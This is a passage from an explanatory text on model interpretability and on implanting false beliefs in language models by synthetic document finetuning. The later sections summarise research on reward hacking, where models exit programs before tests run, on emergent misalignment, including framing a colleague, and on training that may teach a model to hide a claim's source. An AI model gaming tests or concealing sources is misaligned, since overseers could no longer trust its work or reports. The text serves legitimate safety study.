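- **Asia:** the swap moved only the country, and the later layers don't use it to work out the continent.
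- **Africa:** the swap copied Melilla's continent as well as its country.
- **Europe:** the model took "Spain" from the swap and worked out the continent from it.

The model would have to usually answer "Europe" across many such cities, in cases where it also says that Tokyo is in Spain. Ideally, it would answer "Europe" after swaps in early layers and "Asia" after swaps in later ones, which would show roughly where it does the inference. None of the RAVEL results above include this test. The early layers would be the hardest part because the country directions that Huang and colleagues found there did not work well on cities outside the training set.

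## Replacing France with China inside a running model

Replacing the whole concept of France with China should change every answer that depends on the country, whereas a RAVEL swap targets a single attribute. Researchers at Anthropic have run the main whole-concept experiments on their own Claude models, beginning with a question about Texas.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin that doesn't involve Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigates which of these it does.

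The researchers built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million learned features replace the MLP neurons. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept, and they grouped the features that share a concept. They then traced which groups activate which others. In the resulting diagram, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

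The diagram describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and Claude named the capitals of other states. The features that make Claude name a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed those features instead, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

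The researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland to find the model's California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that isn't an American state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

So the model does use Texas to reach Austin. It also seems to have the direct link, because Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. They say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes.

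Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found much the same route in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of learned features. For the Dallas question, an automatic method picked out 257 influential neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups the Claude study found. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, but the researchers did not swap in another state. The match between the groups is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions, but it is reassuring that a different model and method gave the same result.

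Both experiments test only questions about capitals. They show that an internal representation of Texas leads the model to answer "Austin", but the model might use a different representation to answer questions about the governor of Texas or its largest city. To find out whether the model uses one representation for many questions, researchers have to make the same swap and vary the question.

### Reading an activation with the Jacobian lens

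To replace France with China inside a running model, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues needed a direction for each concept that didn't come from any particular question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes their method, the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

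Imagine nudging the residual stream at one position, halfway up the network. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector at that position and at every later one. If the nudge is small, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the size and direction of each change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

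Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at position t after layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at position t′, which is either t itself or any later position. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens roughly describe the activation.

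The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one prompt. In a prompt that asks for a capital, an internal "France" makes the model more likely to write "Paris". In a recipe, it might lead to "butter". Over many passages, these effects should largely cancel, leaving a general tendency to write "France".

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token, so the rows for "France" and "China" give the directions for France and China at layer ℓ. Finding these directions requires no labeled examples or training on swaps, so a successful swap can't be a result of such training, as it might be with distributed alignment search.

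An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were a final one. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appears at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens and tops the list from layer 22 to layer 24, while nothing about spiders appears with the logit lens until after layer 26. However, the Jacobian lens mostly returns noise in roughly the first third of a model.

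The readout can also contain judgements that a model doesn't write down. It included "fake" and "fraud" while Claude Opus 4.5 was reading invented search results, so the lens may help researchers check whether a model accepts a claim they have implanted.

### One swap for every question about France

A readout shares the weakness of a probe, since a model may carry the word "France" without using it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore exchanged the amounts of France and China in the residual stream. Let V be a matrix with the two directions as its columns:

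c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It finds the two amounts, c_France and c_China, that best account for h along these directions, and σ exchanges them. Multiplying out the second line gives

h_new = h + (c_France − c_China)(v_China − v_France)

If the vector contains five parts France and one part China, it ends up with one part France and five parts China. The part of the vector at right angles to both directions stays the same.

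The researchers made this change at every token position, through a band of middle layers. They used the identical swap whatever the prompt asked:

| Prompt | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | Beijing |
| Most people in France speak | French | Chinese |
| France is on the continent of | Europe | Asia |

After the swap, the model wrote "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", so the swap did more than push it towards writing "China", even though the lens defines its directions by what the model tends to write. Later layers evidently used the China direction to look up facts about China, and each prompt determined which fact.

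Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members and four questions. That gave 12 ordered pairs to swap in each category, and testing every pair on every question made 192 trials in total. The correct answer for the swapped-in member became the model's top choice in 76 trials, or 40%.

The success rates behind that average varied widely by category. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. Swaps between months sometimes worked, and swaps between animals rarely did. Only six country trials failed, so at least six of the 12 country pairs worked on all four questions. For these pairs, then, the model used one internal state for several different answers.

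In most failures the model kept its original answer, though the new answer often rose in the list of likely answers without reaching the top. Gurnee and colleagues then doubled the strength of the swap, subtracting twice as much of the old concept and adding twice as much of the new. This raised the number of successful trials to 101, or 53%. The extra successes are slightly weaker evidence, because a double swap no longer simply exchanges the two concepts and may put more of the China concept into the vector than any ordinary text would.

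The best predictor of failure was how weakly the original concept was present before the swap, measured by the cosine between the residual stream and the concept's direction. The cosine was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The swap formula makes this kind of pattern almost inevitable, because if c_France is barely larger than c_China, their difference is close to zero and the swap changes almost nothing. A failed swap of this kind therefore can't show that the model lacks a shared representation of the concept, since it may have one that points in some other direction.

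Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model handles small numbers differently or just represents them along directions that the lens misses. Swapping numbers does change the answer in at least one other setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it 70, which is 63 + 7. The model was therefore calculating with these intermediate results. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had practically no effect, so the first addition seems to happen where the lens can't detect it.

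*J-Space* treats the 76 trials as meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept, but not as evidence that the concept fully controls the answer. This conclusion seems right for the whole set, but rather too cautious for the trials on countries.

The country result concerns only one of the two kinds of connection. It shows that the model uses the same representation of France to answer questions about the capital, the language and the continent, but not that any of these facts depends on another. A table with a row for China listing Beijing, Chinese and Asia would also pass the test, as long as every question used the same row label.

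### Swapping a concept that the prompt never names

Prompts with an unstated intermediate step are a better test of how facts combine. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

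They tried this on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the intermediate with a random member of the same category. The answer changed to match the new intermediate in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The questions rely on facts from pretraining, so the result is compatible with the finding that smaller models fail to chain newly learned facts without writing anything down.

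Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction could change the answer from 8 to 6 even if the model never used the animal to work out the number of legs. The spider direction might contain a little of the 8 direction, and the ant direction a little of the 6 direction. In that case, the swap should take effect at the same depth as directly replacing 8 with 6. The researchers applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers and found that the spider swap took effect about 17% earlier, at the median. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number.

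The same timing counts against a second explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general French direction with a direction for capital cities and arrive at Paris in one step, without first identifying France. If so, the France and Paris directions would both be proxies for the general French direction, and swapping either should work about equally well at the same depth.

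Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who wrote a commentary on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), repeated some of the experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. He still thinks the one-step explanation is unlikely, but the timing result may not hold for every question or model.

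Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split the result into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values.

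These averages come from many different clues and questions, so they are fairly good evidence that the model forms one state from many inputs. They also show that most of what distinguishes the China state from those of the other intermediates has hardly any effect on the answer to a two-hop question. It isn't clear what the model uses that part of the state for.

Another swap works across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" next to the Chinese answer. The researchers swapped these for the English words "long" and "longer", and the model answered 长 ("long"). This fits the translation experiments, in which a vector averaged over several languages could stand in for a word. But it is weaker evidence than the example about the spider's legs, because "big" is itself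 the answer in another language. If the directions for "big" and 大 are similar, swapping one partly swaps the other.

### A passage that stays Spanish

The same paper contains good evidence that a swap can change some uses of a concept without changing others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, then replaced Spanish with French inside the model at the tokens of the question that followed.

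| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had put a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model now treated the whole passage as French, it should no longer have detected the change of language. Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed with the swap almost every time, and the last two hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, so a researcher can't tell from its presence there whether the model is using it.

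Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a split between flexible and automatic uses. In a flexible use, the model takes the language and applies whatever operation the question calls for, such as finding an author. Writing the next Spanish word is automatic, and the model can do it another way. For example, the swap covered only the question, so the model could pick up vocabulary and grammar directly from the Spanish passage in the prompt, without using a general idea of Spanish.

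The researchers found a similar split in how the model handles the length of a line of text. When it continues a passage with regular line breaks, it breaks the line at about the right column, but numbers appear in the readout only when it is asked for the character count. In one passage, swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the researchers asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. It didn't move the line breaks, but this adds little evidence because there were almost no numbers to swap while the model was continuing the passage. The absence of numbers is still informative. The model must have had the line length in some form to break the lines correctly, and it produced a number only when it needed one to answer a question.

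The model can use the direction for a country differently even in two questions about that country. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a country, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed the France direction from the earlier part of the range of layers where the lens works, the model could still name France. But when asked for a different country, it said "France" roughly five times as often as before. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. So the model seems to use the France direction in the earlier layers to rule France out, and in the later layers to say its name.

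A broader test removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. The heaviest version brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Recognising the right answer among several options apparently depends less on this shared format than recalling it does. Accuracy on school maths problems also fell much less when the model wrote out its working, as expected if the written steps replace the internal ones.

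The distinction between flexible and automatic processing doesn't yet predict much. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the lens directions, but that would make the distinction true by definition. They admit that they can't say in advance which kind a new task will be. They list recalling a single fact as an example of automatic processing, yet naming a country's capital looks like recalling a single fact, and swapping France for China changes the answer.

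In the Spanish experiment, the model held the language of the passage in at least two usable forms, and the swap replaced one of them. This makes it hard to tell whether a change has spread. A researcher who asked only about authors and currencies would conclude that the model now treated the passage as French, while one who read only the continuation would see no change.

### Objections to the lens

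The most obvious limitation is the vocabulary, because the lens has one direction for each token and many concepts take several tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up only as the fragment "phot". Some swaps may therefore have failed because the lens had no direction for the word, even though the model had the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a second method, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, averaged the activations just before the word would appear, and corrected for how activations vary in general. When they used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the first fragments of the two names did not work.

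The template lens performed about equally well on words of one to four tokens, whereas the original lens got much worse as words got longer. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step, and a two-hop test depends on detecting that step.

The lens has a second weakness that a longer vocabulary wouldn't fix, which is that it returns a bag of words without the relations between them. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" together, but not that eight is the number of the spider's legs. Facts are relations between things, so a readout containing both "Paris" and "Italy" wouldn't establish that the model places Paris in Italy. Only the swaps provide evidence about how the concepts combine.

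The directions are also approximate, because averaging over unrelated passages picks up noise. Nanda expects this to harm swaps more than readings, since a swap along a slightly wrong direction removes only part of the old concept and disturbs other things. This would lower the success rates, so 70% may understate how often the model relies on an intermediate. It could also produce odd side effects, especially at double strength. Nanda still regards the two-hop swaps as some of the most convincing evidence in the paper.

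A test on GPT-2 seems at first to be stronger evidence against the Jacobian lens. On GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, the older logit lens predicted the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers compared, and on GPT-2 medium it did so in 22 of 23. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, because using 150 passages instead of 30 made hardly any difference, and Gurnee and colleagues got good results on Sonnet 4.5 with as few as ten.

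But they had found the same thing on their own model, where their Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses they compared at predicting the next token. They attribute this to its purpose. In the middle of the question about the spider, a lens that predicts the next token should show "8", while one that reveals the intermediate step should show "spider". In all six sets of prompts they tested, they found more of the known intermediates with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens, though the margin on two-hop questions was modest. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer more often in all three sizes of Claude.

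This reply covers most of the GPT-2 result, but the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens two to five places ahead, even though it is supposed to capture what a model may write later. The lens could detect a general tendency to mention a topic without predicting the exact word three places ahead, so this failure doesn't discredit it. GPT-2 small may also have few intermediate steps to find. The GPT-2 test included no swaps, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether models that small have a shared format like the one they found in Claude.

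## Implanting a false belief with thousands of documents

Models normally learn that Paris is in France by training on many texts that mention or assume it. Swaps and ROME edits don't resemble this process, but synthetic document finetuning imitates it for a false claim. Researchers have one language model write thousands of documents that all treat the claim as true, then train another model on them.

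In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) study how far a claim implanted this way behaves like ordinary knowledge. They call this belief depth. They test whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal states for the claim resemble those for true statements. "Belief" is shorthand for what these tests measure and doesn't imply that the model has beliefs as people do.

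### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The process starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. They give background, supporting reasons and likely consequences, so they settle questions that a single edit leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. For Paris, the description might be that France ceded the city to Italy by treaty, that Parisians still speak French and that Lyon is the new French capital.

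The remaining steps are as follows:

1. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and thinks of specific documents of each type.
2. It writes 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They finetune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict this text, but not the tag itself.

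The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The tag lets the model learn that these documents come after it. Without these precautions, a model taught a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy. Writing the documents for one claim costs about $80.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the best one. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence facts and used AlphaEdit to write each fact into the model as a separate edit.

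They tested 24 claims in four categories:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | A failed uprising against the Assad government in December 2024 |

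### Cakes at 450°F

One of the egregious claims is that professionals bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested how widely a model applied such a claim with three kinds of task:

- **Downstream tasks:** the model writes code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe. It has to choose a temperature, but nobody asks what the right temperature is.
- **Causal implications:** the model advises on temperature-related safety in commercial bakery kitchens.
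- **Fermi estimates:** the model makes a rough calculation of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

Finetuned and prompted models both used most of the implanted claims in all three kinds of task. The prompting result fits the success of prompting on RippleEdits. Both kinds of model did worse on egregious claims, especially in downstream tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit seldom used the claims, although the edits sometimes worked for one aspect of a claim.

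High scores on events after the training cutoff mean little, because the unedited model often favoured the false version too. The researchers had chosen surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad government, so the false version, in which the government survived, was more predictable. More generally, the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question explained around 60% of the variation in how well the finetuning worked.

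### Arguing with the model

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Another implanted claim was that they narrowly approved it. The researchers then told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model switched to the true result, but the finetuned one still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When another model disputed this over several turns, the finetuned model defended the false result with details from the implanted description, such as high turnout in rural counties.

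In general, warnings and arguments had little effect on most finetuned claims, but they made prompted models give up many of the claims they had been given. Longer reasoning didn't have much effect either. Qwen3-32B, finetuned in the same way, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One of its responses mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still ended with 450°F.

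Implanted beliefs were more fragile when the claims were egregiously false. The model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. The model evidently still contained the inverse square law, much as GPT-2 still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris when a prompt left out the tower's name.

An isolated mapping could be just as hard to argue away, so robustness is weaker evidence of connected knowledge than the three indirect tasks are. It may even be evidence against connection. When Slocum and colleagues showed models outside facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the models often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and kept both the claim and the facts. If the claim were well connected to the rest of what a model knows, the contradiction should force the model to revise one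 or the other.

Finetuned models changed their answers when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search that returned the false account changed the original model's answers about as easily. Both results seem to reflect how much models rely on search results rather than a particular weakness of implanted claims.

### True, according to a probe

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on the 70B model's layer 35 activations, using 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. They then applied the probe to the true and false answers to a question about each implanted claim. A claim passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

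Most claims passed after finetuning, except the most egregious ones. But most also passed after prompting, even though prompted models quickly abandoned their claims when challenged. Adding the warning about false finetuning lowered the probe's scores more for prompted models than for finetuned ones. So the probe seems to track what a model currently treats as true, which may differ from what it would answer after a challenge.

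Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test for any linear difference between false implanted claims and true ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had done no finetuning. They trained what they call an adversarial probe to distinguish true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the last one, repeating this for every topic. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which topics appeared in the synthetic documents.

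The probe still detected most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left the true implanted claims out of the probe's training data, it detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff, but still mostly missed two of them.

The probe may detect a claim that the model doesn't reject. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than web text does, and the probe's direction partly matched features for what is normal or conventional. It also matched features for falsehoods and hypothetical scenarios, which suggests disbelief more strongly. Neither result directly shows whether facts are connected. A model could represent "cakes bake at 450°F" exactly as it represents true statements and still not connect it to the price of oven repairs.

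### Why documents reach further than an edit

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on the indirect tasks.

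This makes sense because a ROME edit is tied to one key, whereas varied documents lead to the claim from many starting points. One document may mention an oven before its temperature, and another may mention the temperature first, so training covers both directions of the fact. A single document can also combine several new facts, which was one of the conditions under which Balesni and colleagues' models could chain facts without writing out the steps.

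The size of the change to the weights doesn't seem to be the main reason. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank-64 LoRA, a form of finetuning that adds a low-rank change to a model's matrices. Rank-one LoRA worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten, so a rank-one change can be enough with enough training. However, LoRA normally changes many matrices, while ROME changes only one.

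The comparison with AlphaEdit is somewhat unfair, because AlphaEdit is designed for a short subject and a short object, and these claims are stories. An edit to "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, the year and the topic identifies it, but then the key at the end of the subject also reflects all the words before it, and the edit attaches to that long phrase. Using more rewordings of each fact didn't help. The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a story, but not how much better documents would do on a simple fact triple like (Paris, country, Italy).

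Training on documents also worked across languages. The documents were entirely in English, but models expressed the implanted claims as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. In Ifergan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, weight edits rarely carried over to a language with a different script. Those models were about a tenth of the size and had to complete sentences with exact names, so the method isn't the only difference. Still, the model expressed the 450°F claim in Korean after training on it only in English, which suggests that it learned the claim in a form that several languages share.

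### Did the model infer the consequences or read them?

The results on indirect tasks are weaker evidence of propagation than they would be if the documents stated only the oven temperature. The initial description includes consequences by design, and the documents are meant to cover as many settings as possible. Some of the 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F may well discuss kitchen safety, so a model trained on them could give safety advice that fits that temperature without inferring anything.

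The published responses contain a lot of recall. One implanted claim is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The description credits this to a Dr. Elena Marconi and includes brain scans by a Dr. James Chen, an analysis of 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the finetuned model recommended it and cited all four. The recommendation might involve some inference, but the supporting evidence came straight from the description.

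The scoring rules also favour recall. For Fermi estimates, the judge counts a response as showing belief in the claim only if it contains specific false details, such as 450°F, and not if the estimate merely shifts in the right direction. If a model inferred that hotter ovens wear out faster and raised its maintenance budget without giving a temperature, the judge would label the response ambiguous, and it would be left out of the score. A model that mentioned 450°F but left the budget unchanged could pass.

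Something like this may have happened with the Fibonacci claim. Slocum and colleagues asked for the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't use the claim and estimated $23.4 million. The prompted model gave the claim as a reason for the growth of such programmes but estimated $23 million. The finetuned model estimated $66 million, including $12.7 million of research income, which the question hadn't asked for. Each estimate comes from a single response, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But the prompted model's answer shows that a claim can appear in the reasoning without affecting the result.

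The effect of varied documents doesn't show whether the model inferred the consequences of the false claim or learned them directly, because more varied documents probably also state more of those consequences. Slocum and colleagues report that training a model on a false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This seems more like inference, since the topic is only distantly related to the law, but a document about it could have been in the training set.

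Another of their experiments suggests that models absorb the text without judging whether it is true. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The models could easily recognise this when asked. Anyone who connected the notice with the text below it would not have believed the text, but the notice weakened the models' belief only in egregious claims. A longer notice that listed the false details had much the same effect.

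To separate inference from recall, researchers could remove every training document that mentions one consequence, such as wear on ovens, and then ask the model about it. They would also have to measure how large a maintenance budget the model proposes and compare it with the budget from a model trained on documents that give the true temperature. Without such a test, the results show that a model will use an implanted claim in many new settings, but not that it infers the claim's consequences.

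### An implanted belief that later training ignores

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested how the model would change under further training, a consequence it could not simply recite. They worked with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing it, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this case can prevent the effect.

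Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could have the same effect beforehand. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues: it spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks and defended it when challenged. It also became more approving of examples of its own hacking.

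The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat on them. If the model treated hacking as acceptable, learning to hack should have caused little misalignment elsewhere. The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, including how often the model invented a violation to frame a colleague. The average was between 0.25 and 0.36 over five runs without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs with them, so the documents made misalignment worse. The instruction in the prompt kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

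In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents stated that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Reward hacking doesn't normally change how a model reasons about ethics. But after training on these documents and then going through the same reinforcement learning, the model justified its moral choices by their consequences much more often, so the implanted claim did affect what it learned later.

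Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour in general. This is plausible, but two experiments on one model can't establish it, and the two claims differ in other ways. The documents had already raised one of the misalignment scores before the reinforcement learning began, so they may have strengthened the old link. "Reward hacking is acceptable" is also a value judgement, and a factual claim, such as one about oven temperatures, might behave differently.

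Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from the usual tests of belief depth. The model used the implanted view in its answers, but implanting it didn't have the expected effect on what the model learned next. Putting much the same message in the prompt did have that effect.

### One model for any claim

Document finetuning needs a new training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears in a special tag. They put each claim in the tag, followed it with documents that assume it is true, and trained the model to predict only the documents. After training the model on many claims, they put a new one in the tag and questioned the model as usual.

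Their main model was Qwen3-8B. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

This experiment avoids part of the problem with recall, because no training document stated the consequences of the unseen claims. When the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model made the simple but real inference that the company would be 28 years old in 2023. But the claim was in the prompt, and models were already known to be able to combine a new fact in the prompt with old ones. The result doesn't show that a model could do the same with a claim stored in its weights.

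The 0.86 is also an inflated measure of how general the method is, because the same generator wrote both the training and test claims. On false claims from FEVER and RippleEdits, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to 0.6 after 4,000. For the same models, the rates on the researchers' own unseen claims were 0.54 and 0.76. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims but rarely did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

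The tag-trained model's beliefs held up less well under pressure than those of a model given ordinary document finetuning. On one set of 80 claims, the tag-trained model still held the claim after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning its source, raised the rate to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this stage may have taught the model to hide where a claim came from without changing how deeply the model believes it.

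They therefore used the Jacobian lens to count how many of the top ten words in the model's middle layers were words such as "false" and "wrong". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false claim and 0.01 for a true one. The tag-trained model averaged 0.01 for both, so it no longer seemed to represent the false claims as false.

The tag-trained model may have learned to stop checking what is in the tag, though, rather than to accept it as true. When the researchers put other false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the trained models showed about 0.3 falsity words, down from 1.74 in the original model. Inside the tag, the count was close to zero. The count did not predict which claims the tag-trained model would defend, except after the reinforcement learning, when claims with more falsity words were somewhat easier to dislodge.

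### Orrenite and the Ondari River

Training a model on documents about things that aren't true may also change how it treats things it has never heard of. Sutradhar and Roger tested this using a method by Nutter and colleagues. They asked the model whether something was real or fictional, started its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They used 24 invented examples, including a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, and matched each with a real thing of the same type.

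The table gives the average probability of "real". The middle row averages 25 models, each finetuned on documents about a single false claim.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Finetuned on one claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained on many claims with the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

None of the implanted claims implies anything about orrenite, so this is the same kind of excessive spread that weight edits produce. The model probably learns to treat unfamiliar names as real because the documents confidently describe people, studies and places that don't exist. The tag reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The effect was smaller for famous fictional things. After finetuning on one claim, the probability the model gave to places like Hogwarts being real rose only from 0.002 to 0.063, presumably because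 it had already learned from many other texts that they are made up.

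## What a passed or failed test shows about knowledge

Suppose a researcher edits a model to place Paris in Italy, and the model still places the Louvre in France. It is tempting to conclude that the model never knew where Paris was, and had only learned to write "France" after "Paris is in". The argument behind this conclusion runs as follows:

1. The edit changed the internal state that the model normally uses to say which country Paris is in.
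2. If the answer about the Louvre depended on that state, it would have changed too.
3. The answer about the Louvre did not change.
4. Therefore no other answer depends on that state, and "Paris is in France" was an isolated mapping.
5. A model that has only an isolated mapping for a fact does not know the fact.

The researcher has observed only that the answer about the Louvre stayed the same, and any further conclusion needs separate evidence. Even if the edit worked as intended, one failed test shows only that one answer doesn't depend on the state. The answer about the dialling code might still depend on it, so the researcher needs failures on many kinds of question before calling the mapping isolated.

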